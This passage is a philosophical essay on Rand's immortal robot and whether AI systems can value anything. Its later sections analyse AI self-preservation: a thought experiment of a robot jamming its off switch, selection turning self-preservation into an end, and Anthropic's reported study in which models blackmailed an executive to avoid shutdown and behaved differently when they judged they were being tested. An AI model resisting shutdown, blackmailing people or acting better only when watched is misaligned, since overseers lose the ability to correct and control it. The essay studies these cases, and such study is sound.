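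Parrish criticizes another part of her case. He quotes her as writing that "no alternative end could replace life as the source of value", because nobody can achieve any other end without respecting life's requirements. He replies that this makes life a precondition of other values, not the ultimate value. His example is a man who cares only about bowling and wants to stay alive so that he can bowl. For this man, life is a means, like the bowling alley. Khawaja would say that this overlooks the explanatory point. But Parrish's example can be extended to a bowler who becomes unable to die. He would no longer have to do anything to stay alive, and he would still want to bowl.

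### Immortality and long life

A reader asked the Atlas Society whether an Objectivist should use a technology that made people immortal, since Rand held that life is the ultimate value but also that values depend on the possibility of death. The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* (2011) answers that no technology could create this dilemma. Immortality in Rand's sense means being unable to die and having to do nothing to stay alive, so an immortal person would have to be able to survive in the heart of a star. Someone with no fixed limit to his lifespan would still need energy and face dangers, so he would still need values.

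Stolyarov reaches the same conclusion in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he answers Objectivists who argue that indefinite life extension would turn people into Rand's robot. He replies that people who no longer aged could still die in car and plane crashes, and would have to keep choosing the treatments that kept them young. They would also have to deal with dangers that few people now worry about, such as ice ages and supervolcanoes. Stolyarov adds that some animals, including tortoises, hardly age, and asks whether the lives of rational beings that had evolved from tortoises would lack a kind of value that human lives have.

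All this is compatible with Rand's argument, properly understood, but Stolyarov rejects the argument itself. He imagines a robot with human ways of thinking, made of materials that never wear out or that instantly repair themselves. He thinks it could still enjoy music, invent things, play games, and paint a picture just to see its ideas take shape in the world. Like Huemer, he assumes that an indestructible being could enjoy things, which Binswanger denies.

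Non-Objectivists also confuse long life with immortality. Anderson (2014), in *Death And Value Reignition*, finds that "immortality" has nearly always meant a longer life that could still end. Hicks avoids the confusion by distinguishing unconditional immortality from a conditional kind, in which people never grow old but must still eat and sleep, and can end their lives if they choose. He concludes that even conditional immortality would not be worth having, because people in a finite world would eventually run out of new things to do, but he adds that "a billion years would be great".

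Hicks says that a conditional immortal would want the power to end his life, because endless boredom would be painful and therefore worse than death, which is merely nothing. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nothing can be bad for a being that cannot die at all. If a bored immortal lost the power to end his life, that view implies that nothing could be bad for him any longer. It seems much more likely that his situation would have become worse.

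Philosophers since Bernard Williams have debated whether an immortal human life would be meaningless. Mitchell-Yellin argues in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that the greatest threat to meaning in such a life would be changes in what the world has to offer, not repetition. Rand's question is different, because anyone who worries that an immortal life would go badly already assumes that it could go well or badly for the person living it.

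### Belief in death, and unlimited power

Kinsella, a libertarian writer, objects that people's actions are guided by what they believe about their mortality, whether or not it is true. A man who is immortal without knowing it, and who supposes that an unusual gene has let him live longer than anyone else, would still look both ways before crossing the road. Conversely, many Christians believe that they will exist forever, and they still value things. Kinsella adds that even an immortal could never be certain that he was immortal, since surviving for thousands of years does not prove that he will go on surviving.

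This is a good objection to Rand's claim that the robot could have no goals, because a mistaken belief is enough to give someone a goal. It is less effective against her claim that the robot has nothing at stake. Rand can reply that the man who looks both ways is wrong about his interests, since he is trying to protect something that was never in danger. The Christian example is more troublesome for her if it includes hell, because a believer who fears eternal punishment does not expect to stop existing but still thinks he has more to lose than anyone.

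Kinsella prefers a related argument by the economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that an almighty being would have no reason to act. According to Mises, people act because they are dissatisfied and cannot fix everything at once. An almighty being could remove any dissatisfaction at once, so it would never need to use means to reach an end. Mises concluded that the idea of an almighty God who acts is self-contradictory.

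The argument resembles Rand's, but it depends on unlimited power rather than immortality. An indestructible robot could still have limited power, so if it wanted a pile of stones, it would have to fetch them.

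## Whether AI systems can value anything

No AI system in use today is much like Rand's robot. Engineers can delete a language model, retrain it to behave quite differently, or ruin it by corrupting its files, and it stops when the power fails. Nobody is likely to build a machine that fits her description because, as The Atlas Society points out, nothing known "provides its own infinite power supply".

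The thought experiment therefore doesn't apply directly to AI. Rand's argument may still exclude AI systems from having values, because it requires a valuer to keep itself in existence by its own action.

A language model seems unable to meet this condition. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, that can sit on a disk indefinitely. Training has fixed these numbers, and a computer uses them to work out each reply. Marc Wittmann, quoted in Mind Matters (2024), makes a similar point about hardware, saying that a computer stored in a dust-free place could continue processing data when switched on a hundred years later. Most animals would be dead if they stopped all activity for even a day. The contrast isn't perfect, since clinics keep human embryos frozen for years and some later grow into healthy children. But a thawed embryo starts taking in nutrients and building its own cells, whereas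 a restarted computer relies on technicians to replace its parts and on a power company to supply its current.

### How readers of Rand apply the robot to AI

An undated post on the Objective Standard's discussion forum, *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Different From Ayn Rand's Immortal Robot?*, starts from Peikoff's treatment of the robot. The writer wonders whether people's fear that AI will harm humans and escape their control assumes that AI would be alive, conscious and capable of "volitional conceptual thought".

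The fear need not assume any of these. A homing missile is not alive and has no mind, but it can still follow a pilot who is trying to get away. The fear does assume that an AI system could act effectively toward a result people don't want, whether or not that result would matter to the system.

In *I asked an AI (Claude) about 'Life as a standard for Value'*, Helen Basberg, another contributor to the forum, expects that AI will eventually become self-aware and will then probably be vulnerable to harm. If nothing threatened it sooner, the eventual death of the sun might give it the goal of interstellar travel. She treats Rand's immortal robot as a different subject, rightly, since her AI could die. But vulnerability alone would not give the AI that goal, as Moen argues using his example of an unfeeling robot. The AI would also need to care about continuing to exist.

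An earlier post from Basberg's account reproduces an answer from Claude, Anthropic's language model, about whether a self-aware AI would follow Rand's ethics. According to the answer, AIs "don't face biological mortality" and might need a different standard of value. On Rand's view, such an AI would need a standard only if it could cease to exist in some other way, such as by being deleted.

George Reisman, an economist who was once part of Rand's circle, argues more directly from life. In a note in Capitalism Magazine (2023), he calls intelligence "an attribute of living organisms" and says that fears of AI treat intelligence as a floating abstraction. Every intelligence known before computers did belong to a living organism, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires life. Reisman adds that computers have no senses or limbs, so they can affect the world only through the people who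 control them. This is out of date, because robots have cameras and arms, and a language model working as an agent can run programs and send emails without a person approving each step.

Other writers combine life with consciousness. The Beautiful Prison's *The Metacognition Problem*, an essay that draws on Rand, asks whether there is "someone whose existence depends on thinking well" when an AI system revises its answer. Whether anyone is there and whether that being's existence depends on what it does are separate questions, and the answers could differ.

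Objectivists who write about the dangers of AI mostly address the first. Robert Tracinski (2024), in *The AI Doomsday Cult*, blames the fear of superintelligence on representationalism, the view that consciousness is a stream of images or data on a kind of internal screen. He says that if this view were right, a chatbot trained on internet text could plausibly be conscious. He thinks consciousness requires direct and independent contact with the world, which a chatbot lacks. In New Ideal's *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a podcast episode from the Ayn Rand Institute, the speakers conclude that a runaway "singularity" is unlikely and that doomsday fears are arbitrary, because AI differs in kind from human conceptual understanding.

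In *Why AI's Biggest Problem May Be Its Own Rhetoric*, Walter Donway (2026) adds volition to the argument. He argues that people know by introspection that they can choose to make the effort to think, question an assumption or suspend judgment. Those who expect "agentic" machines assume that the human mind is only a complicated mechanism, an assumption Donway considers highly controversial. He accepts that fear of a conscious, superintelligent machine would be reasonable if anyone could build one.

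None of these three arguments depends on Rand's robot, and new technology would affect them differently. Tracinski's argument would weaken if a robot learned about the world through its own cameras and hands. An argument from life would not, because the robot would still not maintain itself as an animal does. Donway's argument could survive even if the robot did both, but the practical danger would largely remain, since a machine without free will can still do great damage.

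### Values from precarious existence

The most detailed recent argument for a conclusion like Rand's comes from outside Objectivism. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues from biology that language models have no inherent values and no drive to survive. He does not cite Rand.

Heylighen starts with autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and repairs its own parts. A cell makes the proteins and membranes it consists of, and it must keep taking in food and expelling waste to do so. A disturbance or shortage can easily stop this precarious process, and then the organism dies. Some conditions therefore help the process and others threaten it. He thinks this difference is the origin of good and bad.

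Natural selection has given organisms mechanisms that respond in advance to what helps or harms them. Heylighen calls them vicarious selectors, a term from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Cell membranes that let in food and keep out toxins work similarly, as do bacteria that change direction when food becomes scarcer. In humans, the selectors also include feelings, beliefs and social norms.

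This gives Heylighen an answer to Huemer's storm cloud example. Hurricanes, flames and rivers also last only while matter and energy flow through them, but outside forces drive the flow. A river does nothing to find water in a drought, while a thirsty animal travels a long way to a water hole.

A language model, he argues, is more like the river, because it produces replies but doesn't produce its own parts. The staff and equipment of a data center keep its electricity flowing, and the supply "plays no role in the AI's decisions". If the power failed, the model would stop. It has what he calls "acquired preferences", which come from human writing and from training on people's ratings of its answers, but they are not connected to any need of its own. Inman Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, likewise writes that AI researchers have overwhelmingly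 built tools that have no motivations of their own and are meant for people to use.

Heylighen's theory is only partly helpful to Rand. His selectors serve fitness, which includes reproduction, so his theory fits Huemer's salmon better than hers does. He also denies that organisms measure everything by one standard. He thinks they have many selectors, which often conflict, and that this makes them more adaptable. He doesn't limit feeling to biological organisms either. He thinks a robot body would not be enough for feeling, because it is mostly inert material that needs only a charged battery, but he leaves open the possibility that people might one day build something autopoietic.

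He also argues that language models cannot suffer. When a prompt leads a model to write "that makes me feel anxious", the weights stay the same, the next user's conversation is unaffected, and deleting the chat removes every trace. Being upset changes a person's hormones, muscle tension and digestion, and affects their later behavior. The lack of lasting effects in the model is good evidence that it has no lasting mood, but weaker evidence that it felt nothing at the time, because a patient with severe amnesia can be in pain and forget it a minute later.

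The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He held that an organism is concerned with its own existence because it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to continue existing. He therefore criticized the cybernetic account of purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, arguing that feedback machines have no needs to act on.

### Self-preservation as a means

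Rand and Heylighen both explain goals by the need to stay in existence. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro instead derived self-protection from goals. He argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself unless its designers prevent this, because it usually can't achieve the goal if it stops existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats intelligence as skill in finding means, which can serve any end. One of his examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

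The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking raised the common suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. His guest, Connor Leahy, asked him to imagine an intelligent robot whose owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible. Suppose the robot's program scores a plan 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and selects the plan with the highest expected score. The robot estimates a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, setting out at once has an expected score of 0.9. Jamming the switch first takes a few seconds but raises the expected score to almost 1, so the robot jams the switch.

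The coffee-fetching robot's score does not include its own survival. If a second robot could deliver the coffee more reliably with the first one's battery, the same calculation would lead the first robot to give up its battery. If the robot were indestructible and had no off switch, it would just fetch the coffee. Its self-preservation is instrumental, meaning that it stays in existence because doing so helps it achieve another goal, in this case fetching coffee.

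An Objectivist can reply that the coffee is the owner's goal and that the robot has nothing at stake. But the off switch is still jammed, so nobody can use it to turn the robot off. A system can cause harm without having values in Rand's sense if it chooses actions for their expected results and those results conflict with what people want.

The example depends on how the designers wrote the score. They could subtract points for interfering with the switch, but they would then have to think of every other way the robot might avoid being turned off.

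Heylighen thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because no real agent could judge everything by one score. He points out that a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider around 4 × 10^88 sequences. A paperclip maximizer that tried to remove every possible obstacle would have to plan for earthquakes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and would never finish. This is a good argument against a perfect maximizer, but chess programs protect their kings and beat the best human players without examining every sequence. Likewise, the coffee robot only has to notice one switch, not list every obstacle.

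### Means that become ends

A selection process can also turn a means into something an agent pursues for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses curiosity as an example. Investigating certain things helped people's ancestors, so evolution gave people an instinct to do it. Someone who hears a squawking noise in the bathroom wants to know what it is, without first working out whether the knowledge will be useful. In principle, a machine could investigate only when it expected the results to help with its task.

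The same distinction applies to staying switched on. Suppose developers train many versions of the coffee robot and keep those that deliver the most coffee. One version might protect its switch only when an interruption would delay the coffee, while another might always protect it. The two could do equally well in training, where there is always more coffee to deliver. They would differ only after the last cup, when the first would let people turn it off and the second would resist. The second robot's self-preservation began as a means but no longer depends on any further goal.

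Heylighen doubts that present training leads in this direction. Developers select models for usefulness to people, which he thinks makes the models submissive and prone to flattery. But he warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favor those that made the most copies, whether or not they were useful. These agents might compete with people for electricity and develop intrinsic values that conflict with human ones. He compares them to computer viruses intelligent enough to adapt.

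This warning is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that values come from autopoiesis. Self-copying software would not make its own chips or repair its own circuits, so if it could still acquire intrinsic values, selection would seem to be enough to produce them. Heylighen might answer that a population of such programs would maintain itself in a looser sense, and he does speak of "a form of autopoietic fitness". Rand could similarly count the programs as alive, since they would last only as long as they kept acting to secure power and make copies. But then her argument would no longer rule out software having values.

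### What a model's choices show

Some researchers have tested whether language models have stable preferences. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked how well a single numerical ranking could account for the choices. The fit was better for larger models. But "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025) found that the preferences models express can shift with minor changes in how a question is asked. Even a stable ranking might only reproduce regularities in human writing, which is what Heylighen means by acquired preferences.

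Basberg's experience suggests that a conversation can easily shape Claude's answers. She led Claude through a series of premises until it agreed that humans would be better off under AI management. She found this amusing, and added that "we may have a problem on our hands".

The most striking evidence of apparent self-preservation comes from a study Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Christopher Horrocks reports in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* that models resorted to blackmail at rates as high as 96 percent.

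Horrocks thinks this apparent will to survive is pattern completion. Language models' training texts include many science-fiction stories about machines fighting for their lives, so when a scenario combines a secret affair with a threatened shutdown, blackmail is the expected next scene. One of Anthropic's results fits this explanation poorly. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. A system that was just continuing a story might be expected to blackmail at least as often when it had identified the story as fiction. But the model may have learned in training to behave well in tests.

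If Horrocks is right, the study is no evidence that the models cared about being shut down. But his explanation weakens Heylighen's case that language models are safe. Heylighen argues that a model chooses plausible next steps, and that these are usually ethical because human authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable. He is confident, for example, that a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. In Anthropic's scenario, however, the plausible next step was blackmail, which would harm the executive just as much if the model were only following a pattern from fiction.

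Further experiments could help separate the explanations. Researchers could tell the model that its replacement will finish the same task, which should reduce the blackmail if self-preservation is only a means of finishing that task. They could also make the situation less like a story, which should reduce the blackmail if Horrocks is right. Neither experiment would show whether shutdown matters to the model, because a system with no feelings could produce any of these results.

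Asking the model would not settle this either. Kirgis's *Claude Opus 4.6 Takes a Values Questionnaire* records an answer in which Claude warned against confusing "values I was trained to express" with "values I hold". That distinction is right, but a model could also have learned it from human writing.
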